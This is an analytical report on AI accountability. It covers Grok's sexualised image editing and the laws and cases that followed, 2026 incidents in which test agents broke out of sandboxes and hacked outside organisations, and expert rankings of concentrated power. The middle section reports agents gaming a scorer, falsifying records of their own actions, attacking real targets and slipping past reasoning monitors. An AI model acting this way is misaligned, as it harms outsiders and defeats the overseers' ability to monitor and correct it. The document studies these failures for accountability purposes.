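Separate owners of the model and the network could have checked each other. A network owner with no stake in Grok could have blocked its account when the first complaints arrived, and an independent developer would have had to worry about losing access to the network's users.

Common ownership is only part of the explanation, because Meta also owns both AI models and social networks. Virginia argues that most major developers designed their products to be unable to make sexualised images. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Common ownership removed an outside check, and the company then chose weak limits. It could also have switched the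 function off for everyone on the same day, which nobody can do with many independent nudification sites. The case gives people who prioritise catastrophic risk reason to worry too, because a developer that neglects safeguards against such predictable misuse may also neglect safeguards against rarer and deadlier misuse.

### Changes to Grok's political answers

Critical researchers also worry about companies' power over what people see and know, and Grok's instructions are some of the clearest evidence of it. In February 2025 users discovered that xAI had told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started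 publishing Grok's instructions.

In July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting praise of Hitler on X. xAI apologised and said an update had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Around the same time, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right by 11 July.

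A few people could therefore change overnight what a chatbot told millions of others, without retraining the model. The episodes do not show that anyone's opinions changed. Users noticed the cruder changes quickly because Grok answers in public on X, but they would find it harder to spot a subtle shift in private conversations. Publishing the instructions helps, but a developer can also change a model's answers through training, which would not show up in the published instructions.

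### What EU law already required of X

Before Grok's editing function appeared, the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, required X to look for dangers like these. The duty has six steps.

1. The European Commission designates a platform as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It designated X in 2023.
2. At least once a year, the platform assesses the systemic risks that come from its service and related systems. These include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to children or to people's physical and mental well-being.
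3. Before the platform introduces a function that could greatly change those risks, it assesses that function separately.
4. The platform takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, for example by redesigning a function or restricting it.
5. An independent auditor checks the platform's compliance every year, and the platform publishes its reports.
6. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can investigate and issue preliminary findings. The company may read the evidence and reply before a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

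The second and fourth steps are in Articles 34 and 35, which *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) applies to Grok. The third step matters most here because it should have made X examine photo editing before anyone could misuse the feature.

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. X treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking users' ages, and rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. The omission shows a weakness in the second step, which is that the company decides what its assessment covers and outsiders can object only afterwards.

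The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether it submitted a separate report before deployment (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case was still open in early December. Such cases can take years. The Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings about scam advertisements on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). At that pace, preliminary findings about Grok would arrive in the second half of 2028.

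The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for transparency breaches concerning its blue check marks, its advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. The fine was unrelated to Grok's images. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to correct the breaches.

### Regulators and courts outside the Commission

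Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Kendall said she expected an update "in days not weeks". Eleven months later, Ofcom has not announced a provisional finding. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, a problem Ofcom considered separate from the reports about Grok. X fixed this, and in October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

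Ofcom (2026) also explained in February that it was not investigating xAI because the Online Safety Act did not allow it to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act covers content that users share with each other, content found through search, and pornography, for which a provider must check users' ages. If someone makes an abusive picture in a private conversation with Grok, the platform duties that would apply on X do not apply, although the model and owner are the same. Common ownership did not close the accountability gap here, because British law treats the company's services separately.

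The British data protection authority is investigating both X and xAI, and its inquiry covers how Grok was developed. Its Irish counterpart is examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's data and whether it assessed the risks in advance, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

French prosecutors have the strongest powers. They were already investigating X over alleged manipulation of its algorithms when they added suspected complicity in distributing child abuse images and the creation of sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris office in February (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk, who had called the investigation politically motivated, did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May investigating judges took over, and prosecutors asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino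 and three companies under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In August the head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section repeated the request concerning Musk in a forthcoming book (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026). A French judge can issue a warrant if Musk fails to appear when summoned.

In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX. Both states rely on consumer protection law. Virginia accuses the companies of lying about their safeguards and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* presents the case as brought on behalf of the millions of Virginians with X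 accounts who were misled. Consumer protection law fits the harm imperfectly, since a woman whose photograph someone altered may never have used X or believed anything the company said about it.

Private claimants have sued more directly over the images. St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January, and xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. Other claimants allege that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and left out standard safeguards. xAI has also sued a 67-year-old user in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to sexualise pictures of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026). Users are responsible for requesting such images, but that does not settle whether xAI should have built a tool that would produce them.

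When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that the legal risks from these disputes over Grok came to more than €460 million, Clubic reported. This is an estimate of possible losses, and the company may end up paying much less. Like Anthropic's prospectus, the disclosure is for investors and gives the people in the pictures no right to an explanation.

### A new ban or better enforcement

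An EU ban on AI nudification tools, which legislators added to the AI Act, began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Companies may not sell or use AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A general image generator can stay on the market if its provider builds in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

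Vergnolle doubts that adding rules is better than enforcing the existing ones vigorously. X had a duty to assess Grok's risks well before December 2025, and a new prohibition would not address the Commission's slowness or US government pressure to enforce less. If regulators cannot act on child abuse images, which are plainly illegal, she sees little hope for harder subjects such as disinformation. Early evidence on the ban supports her point about enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, although that is too soon to judge the law.

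The older duty, in the Digital Services Act, is also broader. It requires a platform to deal with gender-based violence and harm to well-being even where each individual image is legal. Many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis, and for adults such a picture may not count as showing "intimate parts" under the ban. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban could settle some of these cases. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

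Supporters of the ban can answer that the risk duty binds only very large services, so a nudification site with 200,000 visitors does not have to write a risk assessment, however much harm it does. The ban applies to providers of any size and covers making an image as well as spreading it, so it reaches pictures that a user makes privately and sends to a victim's classmates. A breach of the ban is also easier to prove. Under the risk duty, a regulator has to show that an assessment was inadequate or a safeguard disproportionately weak, and a company with good lawyers can dispute either claim for years. Ofcom's position on the standalone Grok service shows that regulators cannot close some gaps without new legislation.

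Timely enforcement would probably have been enough to deal with the images on X. X should have assessed the editing function before releasing it, and even a brief assessment would have shown that people might use it to undress others. The EU did need something like the ban to deal with small websites and private image generation.

Neither law helps much if a regulator acts only after a long investigation. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases. Ofcom has no comparable power of its own and must go to court. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggests giving the regulator a power, with limits and safeguards, to order a company to act while a case is still open. Such an order could have suspended photo editing in the first week of January, when Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images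 an hour.

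## Break-ins by AI models during testing: who answers for what a model does

xAI released the tool that made Grok's sexualised pictures, and users asked for each picture. In 2026 AI models also did things to outsiders that no user had requested, often before their developers had released them. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered other organisations' computer systems during tests, and a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Critical researchers hold that accountability lies with a system's builders. These incidents are a hard case for that view, because the builders could say that they had neither ordered nor expected what their models did.

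### What happened during the tests

Developers test a model's hacking skills to learn how dangerous it could be. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers usually remove the safeguards a public product would have to see what the model can do without them. They rely on a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, to keep the model away from real systems.

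| Developer | Outsiders affected | Date of break-in (2026) | How the developer learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | A security alert on 19 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident | January, and from April | Its own review of past tests | 30 July and September |
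| Google | Three companies | May | Someone informed Google at the end of July | 18 September |
| Meta | One unnamed company | Not given in August | Not given in August | 5 August |

OpenAI's case was the largest. It was running many copies of its models, called agents, on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. It intended the agents to work separately and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents instead used an internal software service as a message board and to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, and attacked mainly to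 find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know what this meant. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether its data were safe. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own agents were the intruders.

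OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published harmful code in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, including one belonging to a security company, whose systems Claude then entered. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

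Google and Meta revealed much less. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Gemini apparently took no information from the three companies it entered. Google thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Huo's National Public Radio report, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026), called Meta's statement brief and vague.

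The Philadelphia incident involved a false tip, not a break-in. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form to say it might have information. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. The police still objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

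### Misaligned models or careless companies

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. The test instructions had told Claude it had no internet access, so Claude had some reason to think everything it found was part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew this account and attributed the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model discounts evidence that its surroundings are real, and "recklessness", a readiness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

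Anthropic's researchers reached this conclusion by rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. If Claude Mythos 5 had published the harmful code only because it was misinformed, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Such signs made it mention possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same signs without the earlier parts of the run, were much more likely to identify the system as real. This is good evidence of a fault in the model. The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and treated it as part of the exercise, but it attacked much less often in reruns that contained hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

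Other observers blame the companies' security. Boyan Milanov, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, told the New York Times that developers are responsible for failing to implement standard cybersecurity protocols (AI Now Institute, *Press*). Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, said she was "taken aback by how long it took them to detect" the behaviour (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

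The companies' own reports support these critics. Anthropic had not checked that the sandbox was closed, had not told Claude which systems were off limits, and was not watching the tests as they ran. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The version it now uses would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

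Both explanations are true, because most of the break-ins needed both a fault in the model and one in the company's precautions. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the OpenAI agents' cheating would have been harmless inside a sandbox that worked. A model that reliably stopped at the first sign of a real target would also have done little damage, even with an open connection. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had also named both causes.

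Anthropic first blamed the set-up of the test, which it shared with a contractor, and later admitted a fault in a product it sells. Critical researchers often suspect that companies talk about misbehaving models to excuse themselves, a suspicion that fits this case poorly.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If security failed, the law can require closed sandboxes, live monitoring and clear limits in every test. If the model failed, developers have to change how they train models, and perhaps slow down until they know how. Neither remedy is enough by itself. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. A sandbox would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic had deliberately sent Claude to live websites. Better training also leaves a large risk. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely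 harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time.

A regulator can nonetheless do more about security than about recklessness at present, because an inspector can verify that a connection is closed and a monitor is running, while nobody has an equally dependable test for recklessness. Anthropic's checks before release did not detect it, and one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

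### Why the model cannot be the accountable party

A model can produce an explanation, as Bovens's definition requires. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers about its conduct and was more willing to admit possible harm when told no outside observer would see the answer. A model also has no money to compensate anyone. OpenAI locked away the weights (the trained parameters) of the model that led the attack, which may protect other people but gives Hugging Face nothing. The developer decides whether to retrain a model, which might look like a punishment, and judges whether the retraining has worked.

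That leaves the developer, which can reply that it neither intended nor foresaw the act. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Feinberg's account of blame requires fault as well as causation, and it is hard to fault a developer for something nobody could have predicted.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the maker fixed the rules it follows. A machine that learns can change its rules as it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame either of them for a growing class of machine actions. Nobody is then responsible, because the machine cannot be blamed either.

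One objection is that responsibility does not require anyone to foresee the exact act. A firm that stores explosives badly is at fault for a fire even if it could not have guessed which spark would start it. OpenAI could not have predicted the agents' message board in detail, but it knew that models cheat on tests, because its researchers had documented the problem for a decade. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models. Each company then turned off the usual safeguards and told models to attack computers. Both could have foreseen that a model might attack the wrong one.

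The philosopher Deborah Johnson raised a different objection in 2015, arguing that technology does not create a responsibility gap by itself, because people decide whether to accept machines for which nobody answers and can assign the responsibility in advance. Strict liability assigns the responsibility for compensation in this way. Matthias's argument is strongest as a point about blame. The philosopher John Danaher has argued that people harmed by a robot may want to see somebody punished and find nobody who deserves it. Any single engineer at OpenAI might not deserve punishment, but that is much less true of the company, which had the late-May observations even though the right managers did not.

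Each incident weakens a developer's excuse that it had no reason to expect trouble. A developer that leaves a hacking test unwatched after July 2026 can no longer use that excuse.

### Contractors and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite danger, that the wrong person will take the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its maker. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the public blame fell on operators and pilots who had struggled with confusing machinery. The caseworker in Ana's benefit case is in the same position.

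Several of the 2026 break-ins, by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, involved Irregular, a small contractor that tests models' hacking skills. Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's (2026) *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Anthropic called the open connection a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's wording is more generous, but in it the company commits to repairs without mentioning compensation.

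Elish's idea describes where blame tends to fall, but not whether the person deserves it, and some operators are careless. Irregular deserves part of the blame because it helped run the environments and could have checked them. The developers deserve more, since they chose the contractor, supplied the models without safeguards and could have demanded proof that the sandbox was closed. Their shared reliance on Irregular also shows that concentration can occur in a small part of the AI supply chain, where one firm's mistakes can affect several of the largest developers.

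Elish's cases also had a human operator at the controls, whereas nobody was watching when the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. The usual remedy of putting a human in charge of the alarms could create a crumple zone where none existed. OpenAI now pages staff when monitoring software reports dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer who guesses wrong would be easy to blame. The rule to pause when in doubt reduces that danger, but only if managers do not punish staff for stopping an expensive training run over a false alarm.

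### Who investigates

Most of the known facts come from the companies whose models did the damage, and outsiders found some of the rest. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged an attack on a German wiki after Reuters reported it, and another on RubyGems, a library of shared code, after researchers uncovered it. OpenAI called its agents' actions at RubyGems "benign". Security researchers allege that agents hit more than two dozen other sites. Affected organisations differ greatly in their ability to demand answers. A small firm that has not noticed a break-in cannot ask for any, whereas Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, met OpenAI's executives and asked for full details and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

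Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's internal Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review. OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies for longer.

| Arrangement | Access | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, August | Three people for six days, with about 1,300 records of agents' activity | Any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the inquiry |
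| Anthropic with METR, October | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, but no veto over reports |
| OpenAI with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, November | An agreed scope for each group | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

In the August inquiry, METR and Redwood corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, and showed that agents had practised falsifying records of their own actions. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the question of whether the company had responded properly. METR stated that the report noted every important removal OpenAI made. METR took no fee, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The investigators wrote that,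 while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they had kept in mind that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill for the next inquiry is in much the same position as the academics Meredith Whittaker described.

Anthropic also signed a separate agreement for METR to investigate its models' break-ins over eight weeks, with a possible extension. The agreement allows METR to see records from outside the dates of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with it. These terms are much better than those of the August inquiry.

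By Bovens's definition, the autumn arrangements provide most of an accountability relationship. The companies explain themselves, and the evaluators can ask questions and publish a judgement. But the evaluators cannot impose consequences, such as stopping a test, fining a developer or ordering it to compensate a victim. Like Bovens's ombudsman, they depend on others to act on their findings, so their reports would have more effect if a regulator had to respond to them. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners have similar access, but they work for a public authority, and a bank cannot refuse them.

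Redactions and delays are sometimes reasonable, since a report that explained an unrepaired flaw would help criminals. They do the most harm when they hide the company's decisions or keep a victim from learning about a break-in. A fair rule would let a company withhold technical details for a fixed time but require it to notify affected outsiders within days.

METR has asked companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate or at least review the worst ones, according to The Decoder. Aviation has a stronger system. In the United States, a federal board investigates air crashes and can demand evidence, and the airline does not choose what it examines. The board leaves punishment to others, and the law keeps its conclusions out of suits for damages, which makes candour less risky for the companies involved. If AI had the same arrangement, claimants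 would have to find their own proof of fault, but investigators would no longer need a company's invitation.

### The case for regulating development before release

MacCarthy and Beier argue that the law should cover the development of a model as well as its release. Most of the models in the break-ins were not yet available to the public, so a rule that applied only to products would have come too late. Governments already regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs, even if those laboratories sell nothing. MacCarthy and Beier add that no sandbox is perfect and no developer can guarantee a model's behaviour. They doubt that voluntary restraint will last, because a company that slows down alone may lose to one that does not. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's incident. The letter called for federal testing standards, containment requirements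 and a duty to disclose.

Anthropic has written much of what such a rule could contain. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to keep the sandbox offline by default and check it before each test. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, state what is off limits and monitor the model live. The guidance is useful, but it makes a private company the regulator of its own contractors and does not bind Anthropic's competitors.

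The main argument against regulation is that hacking tests are a safety measure. If the law makes them expensive or punishes every accident, developers may run fewer of them and release models they understand less well. Strict rules could also drive out small evaluators and university researchers, leaving the largest companies to test their own products. A model may also behave differently in a sealed environment, which is less realistic. These concerns justify limiting the duties to tests in which a capable model runs without its normal safeguards, and requiring testing as well as regulating it. But they are weak reasons to exempt the tests altogether, since closing a connection and running a monitor cost little compared with training a frontier model.

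### What the incidents mean for critical researchers

The incidents strongly support the demand that builders be held accountable. People at the companies chose the tasks, removed the safeguards and did not monitor the tests. In several cases, the affected organisations learned of the damage only because a company chose to tell them. Calling the agents "rogue" obscures these decisions. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors warned in 2023 that talk of digital minds would have a similar effect.

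The same incidents count against the advice to treat powerful AI as imaginary. Hundreds of agents divided up work, found flaws that human experts had missed and broke into a company outside their task. Futrelle, writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, argues that people who distrust the industry should therefore demand aggressive regulation and also be afraid. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained in July that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

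People still disagree about how much the attack implies. MacCarthy and Beier quote Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her figure is an informed impression, not a measurement. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign in its own, smaller incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task. But an agent can do great damage without a goal of its own, as it could if it broke into a hospital's systems.

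The incidents do not undermine the position of Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist. According to AI Now's summary of her comments to Wired in November, she separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and recommends established risk assessment methods. Engineers who use those methods on a chemical plant ask what could fail, how badly, and which barrier would stop it. They can require a second barrier without first agreeing on the probability of human extinction, and so can a regulator who finds that a developer relied on a single sandbox.

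## How experts and companies rank concentrated power among AI risks

The kind of risk assessment Khlaaf recommends starts with a list of what could go wrong, and someone then has to rank the items. In 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland published two studies that compare concentrated power with 23 other AI risks. In the first, specialists judged how severe each risk is and put concentrated power near the top. For the second, the researchers checked which risks the world's largest companies mention in public and found that none mentioned concentrated power.

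### How 272 experts judged the risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see the others' answers and reasons. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Experts qualified with two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those whose region is known were from North America or Europe, and only two people were from Africa. About 45% worked at universities, and nine people worked for frontier AI companies. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it did not influence the results.

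The 24 risks come from a database that MIT researchers compiled from 74 earlier lists. One is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which covers AI-driven concentration of power and resources, especially among those who own or have access to powerful AI. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 80 claimed expertise in this one.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. An expert who gave 20 points to level 5 (catastrophic) and 80 to level 3 (substantial) would put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the mean severity at 3.4 (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or a comparable political disaster such as a permanent authoritarian government. Experts did this once assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming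 that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones.

Power centralisation had the fourth-highest mean severity, 3.47, which was 0.02 points below the three risks above it. The experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to 11%, a smaller drop than for any of the three higher-ranked risks. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so technical measures alone can hardly reverse centralisation. When all the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

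Experts agreed much less about how likely a catastrophe is than about who is exposed. Power centralisation was one of the more divisive risks because there is no historical record for estimating its probability. For ratings of exposure and responsibility, the researchers counted a consensus only if 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most experts chose the median itself. The panel reached a consensus that AI users are "extremely vulnerable" to power centralisation.

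The experts rated developers of general-purpose models 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar scores. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors also wrote that accountability lies with the builders, but the panel held public authorities about as responsible. Saeri and colleagues add that as long as AI lacks the mandatory standards and liability rules of other dangerous industries, the people most exposed to harm have little recourse and those most responsible face little pressure to act.

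The 18% figure calls for caution because the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts did. The figure is better evidence of how worried these specialists are than of how likely such catastrophes are. The ranking is more useful, though the 0.02-point gap between first and fourth place is too small to distinguish them.

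### What the largest companies disclose

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, October 2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including every company's annual report, and searched almost all of them for 165 AI-related terms. They used a language model to mark which of the 24 risks the company acknowledged as real or relevant in each of the 7,085 resulting passages. A human reviewer then checked the result for every company and every risk. In a test on 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders more closely than the coders agreed with one another. The researchers also invited the companies to make corrections, and 16 replied.

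Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, with 41 companies mentioning it, followed by weapons and cyberattacks. None of the 200 companies acknowledged power centralisation. The table compares the companies' statements with the experts' five most severe risks.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical precautions | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
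|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 4% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 35% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | 16% |

Across all the risks, the experts' severity ratings and the companies' statements were unrelated (a correlation of −0.16, with a margin of error that includes zero). Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some precautions, but companies so rarely said which risk a precaution addressed that nobody can calculate how many are doing anything about concentrated power.

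Companies leave concentrated power out of their annual reports partly because these reports warn investors about things that could hurt the company, such as discrimination lawsuits and hackers, and concentrated power usually benefits the company that has it. A developer that said its own AI concentrates power would also give competition authorities useful evidence. Companies do report concentrated power when others hold it over them, as Anthropic did when it told investors how much it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI were not in the sample because neither had listed its shares when the researchers selected it.

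Many of the 200 companies are miners, retailers and manufacturers with little reason to discuss who controls AI. The 13 developers of general-purpose models among the largest 100, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, are a fairer test. Eleven of them acknowledged discrimination, the subject on which Gebru and other fairness researchers first challenged the industry. Two acknowledged that AI might act against human goals, and none acknowledged power centralisation or that their own ownership of AI products might be a problem.

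Saeri and colleagues used the experts' ratings to rank 23 of the risks by how much responsibility each kind of company bears for them. Power centralisation came sixth for companies that supply computing or data and last for companies that deploy AI. This fits the AI Now Institute's argument that control of infrastructure matters most. Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a few common risks, and on others according to their industry and their role in AI. They cite evidence that British companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors once they had to report their emissions.

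This method is less promising for concentrated power, because a company can save money by cutting emissions but loses money by giving up a dominant position. A regulator would learn little from a general statement that AI may concentrate power, and more from contract terms like those the Federal Trade Commission had to order companies to reveal.

### One label for different fears

The experts' written comments show that they rated power centralisation with different harms in mind. One noted that ten companies, most of them in AI, made up 38% of the S&P 500 index by that expert's count. Another expected large companies to squeeze out start-ups, costing investors up to $10 billion. A third imagined AI companies selling their data to a government that would use it for surveillance. At the catastrophic level, one expert could therefore have been thinking of financial losses and another of the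 end of democracy. The 18% average combines these fears, so it is not an estimate of how likely the experts thought any one of them was.

Critical researchers mostly use "concentrated power" to mean the power that a few companies already have because they own the chips and data centres, and reach the audiences, that large models need. Researchers who put catastrophic risk first more often use it to mean one of two future developments.

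### AI-enabled coups

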